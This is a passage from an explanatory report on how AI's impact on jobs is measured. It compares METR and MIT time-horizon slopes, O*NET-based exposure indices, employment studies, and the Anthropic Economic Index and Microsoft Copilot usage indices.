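We can check METR's figure against its horizons for 80% success. Kwa and colleagues found that these are four to six times shorter than the horizons for 50% success. Going from 50% to 80% adds 1.386 to the log-odds. If a task must be five times shorter to produce that rise, the slope is −1.386 / log₁₀ 5, or about −2.0. With a slope of −1.08, the 80% horizon would be about 19 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

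The −1.08 figure would make sense if Mertens and colleagues fitted one curve to all of METR's models together. Those models range from GPT-2, which fails at almost every task longer than a few seconds, to o3. Combining them flattens the curve. For individual models, the gap between METR and MIT is probably closer to sevenfold than fourfold.

### Explanations for the gap

Most newer models complete METR's shortest tasks almost every time, and O*NET has no tasks that short. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99.

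*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines the shape of METR's curve in more detail, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. METR's data therefore also have a flat stretch, but it can't explain the MIT result, because about nine tenths of the MIT ratings are for tasks of half an hour or more, where METR's curve is steep again.

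Errors in the MIT durations are a more serious possibility. If raters often mistake short tasks for long ones, or the reverse, the slope looks flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues tested this by starting from a slope of −1.08 and adding random errors to the durations. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5. With errors that large, half of all two-hour tasks would be reported as taking less than 22 minutes or more than 11 hours.

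The researchers consider errors that large implausible. They probably are, although the contractors' times for METR's own software show that people can differ this much when only some of them know the project. By a rough calculation, even a median error of a factor of two would flatten a slope of −1.08 to about −0.74. So errors could explain part of the gap, but it would take even larger ones to turn METR's −2.0 into −0.27.

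Combining 41 models in one curve doesn't seem to explain the flat slope either. Mertens and colleagues also fitted a curve for each model, and with few exceptions these were no steeper than the combined one. They got a similarly flat result with a different type of curve, which assumes that fatal errors occur at random as a task goes on.

Mertens and colleagues suggest that the tasks themselves may be the most important factor. METR's tasks often consist of steps that depend on each other, so one mistake can ruin the result. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right, it completes ten steps in a row about 60% of the time, but a hundred steps about 0.6% of the time. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores this kind of explanation for METR's results.

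By contrast, if the risks slide in a twelve-slide status presentation is weak, the other eleven may still be good enough for the steering committee. A longer presentation gives the model more chances to make mistakes, but most of them don't make the whole presentation unusable.

The explanation is plausible, but neither data set tests it directly. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that time-horizon data never include the same task at two lengths. An eight-hour programming task may be harder than a one-hour task because it has more steps, or because it requires rarer knowledge. On METR's average slope, success also falls from 60% to only 17%, while the simple calculation with a 95% chance of success at each step predicts a fall to 0.6%. Models may be correcting some of their mistakes.

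The MIT study's format could produce a flat slope even if the underlying work had many dependent steps. The length limits kept the AI's assignment about the same size whether the task would take a person ten minutes or a week. METR gives a similar explanation for the video questions, where a longer video hardly changes the number of steps needed to answer.

Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit would, if anything, have hurt the answers to long tasks and made the slope steeper, and that most answers weren't close to the limit, since 84% had fewer than 600 words. But the models were given the limit in advance and could plan a short answer from the start. The flat slope is therefore good evidence about length-limited text answers, but weaker evidence about complete long assignments.

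### Slopes by job family

Mertens and colleagues also estimated a slope for each of 22 job families. The intervals here are calculated from their standard errors:

| Job family | Ratings | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal Care and Service | 1,770 | −0.39 | −0.61 to −0.17 |
| Architecture and Engineering | 2,725 | −0.34 | −0.50 to −0.18 |
| Computer and Mathematical | 5,755 | −0.29 | −0.41 to −0.17 |
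| Management | 6,510 | −0.28 | −0.40 to −0.16 |
| Office and Administrative Support | 5,680 | −0.14 | −0.28 to 0.00 |
| Healthcare Practitioners and Technical | 5,235 | −0.06 | −0.20 to 0.08 |
| Legal | 600 | 0.07 | −0.32 to 0.46 |
| Farming, Fishing, and Forestry | 175 | 0.21 | −0.63 to 1.05 |

In eleven of the 22 families, the slope can't be distinguished from zero, sometimes only because there are few ratings. Healthcare practitioners have enough ratings to conclude that length makes little difference. Legal work has too few, so its true slope could be as steep as that of most other families, or success could even rise with length.

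Computer and mathematical work is the job family closest to METR's tasks, but its slope is only −0.29. If METR's slope were steep just because software work is different, this family should have a much steeper slope. How the two groups test software work probably matters too. METR's agents have to produce something that passes an automatic check, while the models MIT tested write a short text for a person to read. A programmer can approve a sensible description of a solution that would fail when run.

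None of the 22 intervals reaches −1.08, so mixing steep and flat job families can't explain the gap.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is useful evidence here because its agents have to submit finished files and don't have a 700-word limit. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the professional had worked on them and calculated each model's success rate in each group. The rates stayed flat or rose slightly as working time increased.

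The center says this is because other differences between the projects matter more than their length. Transcribing a piece of music can be quick for a professional, but AI still can't do it reliably. Current models finish some digital art and programming projects in minutes that take a person hours. Because the projects vary so much, the time a person needs is a poor guide to what is difficult for AI. The center concludes that a time-horizon curve fits the data badly.

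This makes it less likely that the flat slope in the MIT study comes only from its short text answers. But the evidence is thin, because even the best model succeeded on only about 38 of the 240 projects. Success could also fall with length within each type of work, such as animation, without showing up in the overall figures if longer projects tend to be types of work that AI does better.

In Anthropic's usage data, by contrast, Claude succeeds less often at tasks that would take a person longer. Together, the results suggest that length makes tasks harder for AI in many settings, but that the size of the effect depends on the tasks and the test. There is no good reason to apply METR's slope to office work in general, or MIT's slope to software agents.

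### Why doubling times mislead

A doubling time depends on this slope as well as on how fast AI improves. If the slope stays constant and the log-odds of success rise by the same amount each year, then

doubling time in years = (size of the slope / yearly gain in log-odds) × log₁₀ 2

For the leading models in the MIT study, the slope is −0.308 and the yearly gain is 0.411. With the same yearly gain, steeper slopes give much longer doubling times:

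| Slope | Doubling time |
|---:|---:|
| −0.308 | 2.7 months |
| −1.08 | 9.5 months |
| −2.0 | 17.6 months |

In all three cases, AI's success rate on a task rises from 50% to about 60% after a year. A worker who does that task would see the same improvement in each case, although the first doubling time is less than a sixth of the last.

The formula can also turn a doubling time into a yearly rise in log-odds. METR's doubling time since 2023 is about 4.3 months. If its slope is still around −2.0, the log-odds of success rise by about 1.7 a year, roughly four times the MIT figure. That would take a task from a 50% success rate to about 84% in a year. So the success rate on such a task rises much faster in METR's data, even though MIT has the shorter doubling time.

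Mertens and colleagues say the rate of progress they found is at the upper end of existing estimates. That holds for the doubling time but, by this calculation, not for the yearly gain in log-odds.

Comparing the horizons themselves can be even more misleading. The July equation from MIT gives the leading models of spring 2024 a 50% horizon of about 31 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out almost two years later, is about 12 hours. The older models have a longer horizon because MIT tested them on different tasks, where even great length lowers the success rate only a little, not because they were more capable. Success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall with task length, so it has no meaningful horizon or doubling time to compare, and the Center for AI Safety continues to use the automation rate as its main measure.

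## Exposure estimates built on O*NET

Testing AI on job tasks is expensive because someone has to write the tasks, run the models and judge the results. Exposure estimates need only the task descriptions, so they can cover every task in O*NET, including the physical ones that most tests leave out. The OECD, the IMF and the World Economic Forum all use such estimates, as Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi point out in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026).

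The usual method for estimating exposure to language models comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who published it as a preprint in 2023 and in *Science* in 2024. They adapted earlier criteria for judging which work suits machine learning.

### Could AI halve the time?

The raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop and OpenAI's best language model. Halving the time counted only if the quality of the work was equivalent, meaning that the person who received it wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped.

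Eloundou and colleagues admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because it is easy for raters to interpret, and they set it fairly high because they expected actual time savings to fall short of the estimates.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI can't halve the time, or quality would suffer | Repairing products after an inspection finds defects |
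| E1 | A chatbot alone could halve the time | Adapting computer technology to new uses |
| E2 | Software built on the model could halve the time | Prescribing allergy medication |
| E3 | The model could halve the time if it also handled images | Reading text from PDFs |

The researchers treat E3 as part of E2 in all their results.

E2 is a generous label because raters could give it whenever they could easily imagine useful software. For example, negotiating a contract gets an E2 in the instructions because each side could write down its point of view and have the model resolve the dispute. The instructions add that many people would have to agree to work this way, which seems a large obstacle in a negotiation.

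### From task labels to an occupation's score

There are three ways to turn the labels into a score for an occupation:

α = share of tasks labelled E1

β = share labelled E1 + 0.5 × share labelled E2

ζ = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

Survey researchers, who design surveys and analyse the answers, have some of the highest scores from human raters, with an α of 75.0% and a β of 84.4%. Those scores fit an occupation with 16 equally weighted tasks, of which 12 are E1, three are E2 and one is E0:

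α = 12 / 16 = 75.0%

β = (12 + 0.5 × 3) / 16 = 84.4%

ζ = (12 + 3) / 16 = 93.8%

For some other results, Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones.

A β of 84.4% doesn't mean that AI can do 84.4% of the job. Suppose the 16 tasks take equal amounts of time and AI saves exactly half the time on each task labeled as exposed. The chatbot alone would save 37.5% of the survey researcher's time, and adding all the imagined software would raise the saving to 46.9%. The real saving could be larger, since half is only the minimum for the label, but β doesn't measure how much larger.

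The best-known results, which use β, are that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19% figure depends heavily on the formula. Using the human ratings, it falls to 3% with α and rises to 49% with ζ. In the Science version, Eloundou and colleagues give a similar range, from 1.8% of jobs with a simple chatbot to just over 46% with current and likely future software. Most of the exposure they found therefore depended on additional software, much of which didn't exist yet.

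### Human raters and GPT-4

Eloundou and colleagues did the human ratings together with annotators who had experience reviewing OpenAI's models. They mostly rated O*NET's detailed work activities, usually without knowing which occupation an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, applies both to casino cashiers, who cash checks in person, and to online merchants, who can do everything on a computer. Rating was easier for GPT-4 in this respect, because it was given each task together with the occupation.

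People's labels and GPT-4's matched 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1. People gave that label to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14%. If both had assigned it at random at those rates, their labels would have matched about 75% of the time. These figures imply that GPT-4 gave the E1 label to only about a third of the tasks that people labeled E1.

Human and GPT-4 ratings agreed far better on whether a task had any exposure, matching 82.1% of the time when chance would give about 50%. So the ratings were similar on where language models might eventually help, but not on where a chatbot would be enough.

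Raters had some disagreements that had little to do with the model's abilities. They differed over meetings and negotiations, where many people would have to change their habits, and over counseling, where people may expect human empathy. They also differed over tasks such as making reservations, which existing software already handles.

GPT-4's labels also depended on the wording of its instructions. When the wording changed slightly, the average occupation score fell from 0.33 to 0.26, with the same model and tasks.

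### New labels for newer AI

The original instructions describe a model that can take in only 2,000 words of context and can't look up recent facts. A task that needed more context or recent facts would probably have been rated E2 in 2023. Ordinary chatbots can now handle both, so many of those tasks should be rated E1 today.

Mouchel and colleagues, who work at MIT but not on the FutureTech study, relabelled O*NET's 18,796 tasks for the AI of 2026. They assumed an agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. Seven models that anyone can download rated the tasks. Each model received news and research passages related to the task and data on the occupation's working conditions. It then had to split the task into parts and base the label on the part that takes the most time.

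Six of the seven models found more direct exposure than GPT-4 had, as one would expect from more capable AI. But the new raters put only 12% to 24% of tasks in E2 or E3, the categories for exposure that depends on additional software or image tools, compared with 41.4% for GPT-4.

Some occupations score very differently in the new index. GPT-4's labels give court reporters a score of 0.96, which is consistent with 13 tasks labeled E1 and one labeled E2. In one version of the new index, they score 0.21, because much of their work happens live in the courtroom. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. We can't tell from the labels which scores are more accurate, because nobody had an AI system transcribe a hearing or prepare a case file.

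The new labels also show how much the weight on E2 and E3 affects the results. It is 0.5 in the formula for β, but Mouchel and colleagues also tried other values and counted the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5. The last column uses a version of their index that they adjusted to fit records of how people use Claude:

| Weight on E2 and E3 | GPT-4's 2023 labels | New labels | New labels, adjusted to usage |
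|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

The same GPT-4 labels can give an estimate of 5.5 million or 74.1 million highly exposed workers. The new labels give a narrower range because fewer tasks are labeled E2 or E3.

Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot determine the right weight, because the weight is how much credit to give for software that nobody has built. That is true when someone first makes the estimate, but a few years later researchers can check which of the imagined products exist and whether they save as much time as raters expected.

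The instructions also had a large effect here. When the researchers removed the passages, the data on working conditions and the requirement to split up the task, the same seven models put 69.0 million workers above the threshold instead of 39.0 million. The researchers removed all three together, so we don't know which mattered most.

The new index isn't clearly more accurate than the old one. Its raters are fairly small models that may underestimate what the leading models can do, and no outside group of people has checked their labels. The news and research passages also cover office work much better than physical work. But the researchers designed the index for regular updates, which makes outdated labels less of a problem.

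Even an up-to-date score misses differences within an occupation. Eloundou and colleagues' method gives junior and senior accountants the same score, even if the junior accountants spend far more time on work that AI could speed up. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) measures exposure from job postings and finds that it varies with seniority and changes over time.

### Other routes to an exposure score

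Felten, Raj and Seamans link AI capabilities to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation, without rating individual tasks. The 2021 version of their measure predates ChatGPT and covers AI more broadly. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) uses it alongside GPT-4's β scores and warns that putting the two on a common scale doesn't make them equivalent. When Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with several older measures at once, the ability-based measure had little connection with theirs.

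The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, built its 2025 index from Polish rather than American task data, combined with worker surveys, expert reviews and AI predictions. The index sorts exposed occupations into four levels. *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) estimates that about 25% of workers worldwide are in jobs with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the highest level. The share with some exposure is 11% in low-income countries and 34% in rich ones because the mix of jobs is different, according to a summary of the ILO's *Generative AI and Jobs* reports.

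*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) comes from a different MIT project than the FutureTech study, though the two are easy to confuse. It catalogues more than 13,000 AI tools and matches them to the skills that 923 occupations require. It counts a skill as automatable if a language model could use an existing tool to do the relevant work, then weights the skills by their importance and by the wages people earn for using them.

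By this estimate, AI can technically perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. In computing and technology jobs, where AI use is easiest to see, the figure is 2.2% of all wages, or about $211 billion. The name compares these jobs to the visible tip of an iceberg.

Chopra and colleagues checked their method in two ways. They found that workers often move between occupations that need similar skills, which supports their description of the labor market but not their judgments about AI. They also sorted states into three groups, first by the exposure of technology jobs only and then by Claude use, and 69% of states were in the same group both times. Neither check tests the 11.7% figure, which depends on AI tools working as well in offices, banks and hospitals as the catalogue implies.

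The ILO's 25% and the Iceberg Index's 11.7% measure different things. The ILO counts every worker in a job with some exposure, even if most of the job's tasks are unaffected, while the Iceberg Index counts only the part of workers' wages that pays for automatable skills.

### The exposure estimate inside the MIT study

GPT-4's screening of tasks for the MIT worker survey also produced an exposure estimate. Mertens and colleagues chose a 10% threshold, which 62.6% of O*NET tasks passed. In the study by Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the E1 label to only about 14%.

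For a ten-hour task to be rated E1, the chatbot would have to save five hours, while anything over one hour is enough for the MIT survey. The lower threshold probably explains much of the difference in the number of tasks. The MIT researchers also told GPT-4 to assume a model that could handle 128,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words, about 50 times the limit in the earlier instructions.

GPT-4 rated each task twice more, once for a model with added software and once for a model that could also handle images, audio and video. Mertens and colleagues didn't use those ratings to choose tasks.

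We can check the exposure labels against the survey. If workers scored AI answers no higher for tasks in GPT-4's top band of expected time savings than for tasks in the lowest band that passed the screen, we would have good reason to doubt that the labels measure what AI can do.

### Do people in exposed jobs use AI more?

People in highly exposed occupations tend to use AI more, as we would expect if exposure estimates identify where AI is useful. Studies disagree about how strong the relationship is.

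*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combines several exposure measures into a corrected score and compares it with a 2024 survey in which workers reported their AI use. Across 333 occupations, the rank correlation between the two is 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. A fairly accurate measure of AI's potential could still correlate weakly with reported use if many employers had yet to introduce AI, and 2024 was early in its adoption.

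*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) is more encouraging. It estimates exposure at several stages of AI development and compares the results with surveys from 2025 and 2026. The scores of Eloundou and colleagues closely track adoption in these surveys. Exposure to earlier machine learning doesn't explain who uses generative AI now. The best predictor of adoption is how much an occupation's exposure rose as AI gained new abilities, so the scores seem to reflect something specific to the newer technology.

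The link with adoption may have another explanation. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) discusses Lambert and Schindler's argument that exposure measures are correlated with the use of other software and with remote work. People who spend the day at a laptop have high exposure scores, but they might also be the first to try any new program. To reduce this problem, *Nine Raters, One Index* compares workers within the same broad occupational class. Two professionals can still differ greatly in how much of their work is on a screen, so the comparison probably doesn't remove the problem completely.

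### Does exposure predict job losses?

The best-known employment study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records for millions of US workers through June 2026. It finds no widespread job displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

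Suppose both groups of young workers started at 100,000 and the less exposed group grew to 110,000. A gap of 19% would mean that the exposed group had fallen to about 89,000. If the less exposed group had grown faster, the same gap could appear without any fall in the exposed group.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not causal estimates. Mouchel and colleagues point out that the study still relies on the 2023 exposure scores. If those scores put some occupations in the wrong group, the true gap could be larger or smaller than 19%.

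*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* shows that highly exposed occupations gained employment in 2020 and 2021, when professional work moved online during the pandemic. A later decline could therefore be partly a return to normal, and the paper warns against reading its own employment results as the effect of AI. A general return to normal would presumably affect experienced workers too, so it explains a gap found only among young workers less convincingly. But companies that hired too many people often stop recruiting before they lay anyone off, which would hurt young workers first.

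Other results are mixed. According to the review *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), Dominski and Lee found that employment and working hours in highly exposed US occupations were lower in early 2025 than two years earlier. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), which uses the ILO's index, reports that employment in Europe grew faster in more exposed occupations. But the European data have only nine broad occupational groups, so a problem among, say, junior programmers could easily go undetected.

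In its March 2026 labor market study, Anthropic found only limited evidence that AI had affected employment. Together, the studies suggest that exposure may help show where young people are having trouble finding work, but they don't support using an occupation's exposure score to predict how many jobs it will lose.

### Exposure as potential

Defenders of exposure estimates can reply that the estimates were never meant as such predictions. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact, and write that technical feasibility doesn't guarantee higher productivity or automation, which also depend on costs, regulation and whether people trust the results. The ILO expects most exposed jobs to change rather than disappear, according to its *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*. Chopra and colleagues compare their index to a map of earthquake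 zones, which marks the places at risk but doesn't predict when an earthquake will happen.

This is a fair answer to anyone who reads a score of 50% as a forecast that half the jobs will disappear. But it also means that neither low adoption nor stable employment proves a score wrong, so a defender could explain away almost any result. Geologists can compare their maps with a long record of earthquakes, while exposure estimates for language models can be compared with only a few years of data. For now, the most direct check is to have AI do the exposed tasks and see whether the work is good enough.

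Even an accurate measure of potential can be a poor guide to what happens to jobs. Anthropic cites a prominent study that identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. Ten years later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. Much of that work could well have been done abroad, but employers mostly kept it in the United States.

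## Indices of what people use AI for

AI companies hold records of millions of conversations, so they can measure which job tasks people use AI for. Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, and researchers at Microsoft have scored each occupation using conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot.

Use is very uneven across tasks. Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 O*NET tasks in Claude's chat conversations from November 2025, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of the conversations. Correcting software errors alone accounted for 6%.

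### How a conversation becomes a data point

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues created the first version of the index in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), using one million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. To protect privacy, they used Clio, a system in which Claude classifies the conversations and researchers see only the totals.

Handa and colleagues arranged the O*NET tasks in a tree to match each conversation to a task. For the project manager's slide outline, Claude would pick a broad group of tasks, then narrower groups within it, until it reached a single task, such as reporting project status.

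The index includes a task only if it has at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. This threshold protects individual users, but it also means a task missing from the index may just be rare.

Claude matches conversations to job tasks by their content, not by the user's occupation. A question about nutrition counts toward dietitians' work even if it comes from someone planning her own meals. Handa and colleagues note that a request for a basic omelette recipe needs no culinary expertise, so the index may overstate AI use in some occupations.

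A job family's share of AI use doesn't measure how many people in those jobs use AI. In a survey of Claude users that Anthropic (2026) published in June, 23% of respondents worked in management, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers apparently use Claude mostly for other things, such as fixing a spreadsheet or writing.

In most occupations, people use AI for only some of the tasks. In the first edition's data, 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and only 4% had it in three quarters or more. Physical therapists had AI use in 25% of their tasks. People used Claude for research and patient education, but not for hands-on treatment. When all the editions up to February 2026 are combined, about 49% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks.

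### Automation and augmentation

Claude also sorts each conversation by how the person and the AI work together. Anthropic groups two of the patterns as automation, in which Claude does the task with little human involvement, and three as augmentation, in which the two collaborate:

| Pattern | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Format this document |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Fix this script, and here is the next error message |
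| Task iteration | Augmentation | Draft a marketing strategy, then add figures to it |
| Learning | Augmentation | Explain how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Check the logic of this database query |

Anthropic classified 52% of chat conversations in November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation. The share of directive conversations rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier chats, encouraged people to collaborate more. It had also switched to a newer model to classify the conversations, which could explain a little of the change.

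The labels describe only what happens inside the chat. If the project manager gets her outline from one prompt and then spends an hour rewriting it, the conversation still counts as automation. A conversation in which someone asks Claude to explain tax law counts as augmentation, even if they did this instead of paying an accountant.

### Chat and programming-interface traffic

Companies can also build Claude into their own software through its application programming interface (API). A firm might have a program send every customer email to Claude and file the draft replies, without anyone opening a chat window. Anthropic began tracking this traffic in the September 2025 edition, Appel, McCrory and colleagues, in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. The January 2026 edition has the fullest comparison, from one week in November 2025:

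| | Chat | API |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer and mathematical tasks | 36% | 52% |
| Education and library tasks | 16% | 4% |
| Arts, design, entertainment and media tasks | 11% | 6% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Use for work | 46% | 74% |
| Directive use | 32% | 64% |
| Estimated time for a person without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Tasks completed successfully, as judged by Claude | 67% | 49% |

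Businesses mostly use the API for programming and for routine office work such as sorting emails and processing invoices. Coursework, creative writing and personal advice are far more common in chat.

Anthropic (2026) reported in March that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of chat conversations with Claude in February 2026. Management tasks had risen from 3% to 5% since November, partly because people used Claude for investment memos and for answering customers. The newest edition, which Anthropic dates to June 26, 2026, puts computer and mathematical tasks at roughly 30% of use, compared with 4% of US employment, but its main text doesn't give a full breakdown by job family.

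API shares are hard to compare with chat shares because they count different units. A chat conversation counts once, however long it is. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits one programming job into many small API calls, and Claude can label each as a separate task. Some of the growth in coding on the API could come from this splitting.

The way people work also depends on the product. In the June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

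### Claude estimates time and success

Anthropic added several measures in the January 2026 edition. Claude reads a transcript and estimates how long a competent professional would need to do the task without AI, how long the person spent on it with AI, and whether Claude succeeded. Nobody outside checks the work with expert grading or times a person doing the task.

By these estimates, the average chat task takes a person 3.1 hours alone and 15 minutes with Claude. These figures probably overstate the time saved at work, because the transcripts don't include any checking or rewriting that happens later. In GDPval, GPT-5's large speed advantage mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for review time.

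Anthropic tested the success measure by comparing Claude's verdicts with a human researcher's on a small set of chats, which it had permission to read because the users had sent feedback. Claude's verdicts matched the researcher's better when it was asked a simple question about success than when it was asked a more elaborate one. Anthropic is confident that its new measures point in the right direction but warns against treating any of them as exact.

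Even a careful reader can't always tell from a transcript whether the work was good. A user may thank Claude for a program that later crashes, or leave without replying because the answer was exactly what she needed. Claude also can't know whether a client accepted a user's slides.

The lower success rate on the API doesn't necessarily mean that Claude is worse at business tasks. On the API, Anthropic can analyse only single requests and responses, some from the middle of a longer session. In a chat, the user can correct a mistake and try again before Claude judges the result. This may also be why success falls more slowly with task length in chat. The trend reaches 50% for tasks of about 19 hours in chat, compared with 3.5 hours on the API.

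Anthropic combines these estimates to calculate how much of a worker's day Claude could do successfully:

effective coverage = sum of (share of working time × success rate) over the tasks seen in Claude's data

Suppose an occupation has ten tasks and the data on Claude use include only two of them. If those two take up 70% of the workday and Claude succeeds 80% of the time on each, effective coverage is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, although only a fifth of the tasks are covered. Among actual occupations, data entry workers have only two of their nine tasks in the data, but one of these, reading documents and entering the data, takes up most of their time. For microbiologists, effective coverage is lower than the share of tasks covered, because the half of their tasks that Claude covers leaves out the long hours with laboratory equipment.

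Anthropic had estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth over the next decade. Accounting for how often AI fails at tasks lowers that estimate to about 1.0 percentage points.

### Microsoft separates the request from the response

The distinction between the user's goal and the AI's action is central to *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which classifies the two separately. If someone asks a chatbot how to fix a leaking tap, the user's goal is to do a repair, but the chatbot's action is to explain something, which is closer to a teacher's work than a plumber's.

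Their main data are about 100,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. To check how well the AI did, they use another 100,000 conversations in which users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI's GPT-4o compares each conversation with the 332 intermediate work activities in the O*NET release they used. It finds about three activities that match the user's goal and six that match the AI's action. In 40% of conversations, the two sets do not overlap.

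Because these activities apply across occupations, Tomlinson and colleagues don't have to decide whether a request for help with a sales letter belongs to a marketing manager or a shop owner. They then calculate an applicability score for each occupation:

score = sum of (importance × completion rate × scope share)

The sum includes only activities that make up at least 0.05% of use. Importance is the activity's weight in the occupation. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which the AI finished the task, as judged by a model. The scope share is the share in which the AI showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. This keeps a small contribution from counting as much as a large one.

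An activity with 30% of an occupation's weight, an 80% completion rate and a 50% scope share adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12 to the occupation's score. The same activity adds nothing if its usage falls just below the threshold. The researchers calculate one score from user goals and one from AI actions, then average them.

Media and communication workers have the highest average score, 0.38, which doesn't mean that AI can do 38% of their work. The scores depend strongly on the 0.05% threshold, so they are better for comparing occupations than for measuring any one of them.

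The scores correlate at 0.73 with the human exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, which is quite high for two such different methods. But their correlation with wages is only 0.13. Earlier exposure studies found a much stronger link with high pay, and Tomlinson and colleagues suspect the difference is partly because some of those studies weighted small and large occupations equally.

Classification is a weak point. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on which activities matched a conversation was about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between people and the model. Judging whether a task was completed is even harder. In a separate test on other chat data, agreement between people was only 0.25, so there may be no reliable human standard to compare the model with. Completion rates do correlate well with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,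 which gives some reason to trust them.

Applicability rose during the nine months, mainly because people used Copilot for more kinds of work. Completion improved less, and scope hardly changed. A higher score can therefore reflect new users or new habits more than better AI. The data also predate today's agents. Tomlinson and colleagues point to a follow-up that applies their method to Microsoft 365 Copilot data from early 2026.

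### Observed exposure

Anthropic introduced a measure called observed exposure in its March 2026 labor market study. It covers tasks that Eloundou and colleagues labelled as exposed and that people already use Claude for at work.

A task with enough work-related use gets full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if people collaborate with Claude. Anthropic then weights the tasks by how much of the working day they take. In a job where people automate 40% of the day's work, collaborate with Claude on 30% and don't use it for the rest, observed exposure is

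0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 55%

Computer and mathematical occupations score 94% on the exposure labels but only 33% on observed exposure. Within that group, computer programmers have an observed exposure of 75%. Thirty percent of US workers are in occupations with an observed exposure of zero because their tasks appear too rarely in the data.

The gap between 94% and 33% shows that a lot of feasible use hasn't happened, but it exaggerates how much. If programmers and other computer workers used Claude for every feasible task and always collaborated with it, observed exposure would still reach only about 50%, because the measure gives collaborative use half weight. The measure also leaves out people who do the same tasks with ChatGPT or Copilot. But it can overstate use too, because a task counts as covered once it passes the minimum amount of use, even if most people in the occupation still do it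 without AI.

Tasks that Eloundou and colleagues labelled as exposed account for 97% of Claude use, so the labels do identify where people find AI useful. The labels and the usage data differ mostly on tasks that are labelled as exposed but don't appear in the data. One example is authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies, which is labelled as fully exposed.

Anthropic also found that for each additional 10 points of observed exposure, the government's forecast of employment growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower. The difference is small, but the older exposure scores show no such relationship. Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. However, workers aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often than in 2022, though this result is only just statistically significant.

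### What the records miss

Each index covers one company's customers. Claude is popular with programmers, so coding makes up a far larger share of its data than of the economy. Researchers have also matched messages to OpenAI's ChatGPT with work activities, as Microsoft's researchers did with Copilot, but they haven't used the results to score occupations. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, writing is more common in ChatGPT use, while Claude use leans toward coding and mathematics. An index built from ChatGPT data would probably make writers look more affected and programmers less.

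A task's share of chats can also fall while people use AI for it more. Coursework dropped from 19% of Claude chats in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026. If the total number of chats rose by about 60% over that period, the number of coursework chats stayed about the same. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to school holidays. It also attributes part of the shift toward personal use to new, more casual users.

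Failures are especially hard to see in usage data because people stop bringing AI the tasks it does badly. Suppose users try 100 tasks and Claude succeeds at 60. The next month they bring back those 60 but only 10 of the 40 it failed. If Claude gets the same results on those tasks, its success rate rises from 60% to 86%, although the model hasn't changed.

Conversely, when a better model comes out, users may try harder tasks, so the measured success rate stays the same or falls. For both reasons, a success rate from usage data is a poor substitute for a test in which every model gets the same tasks.

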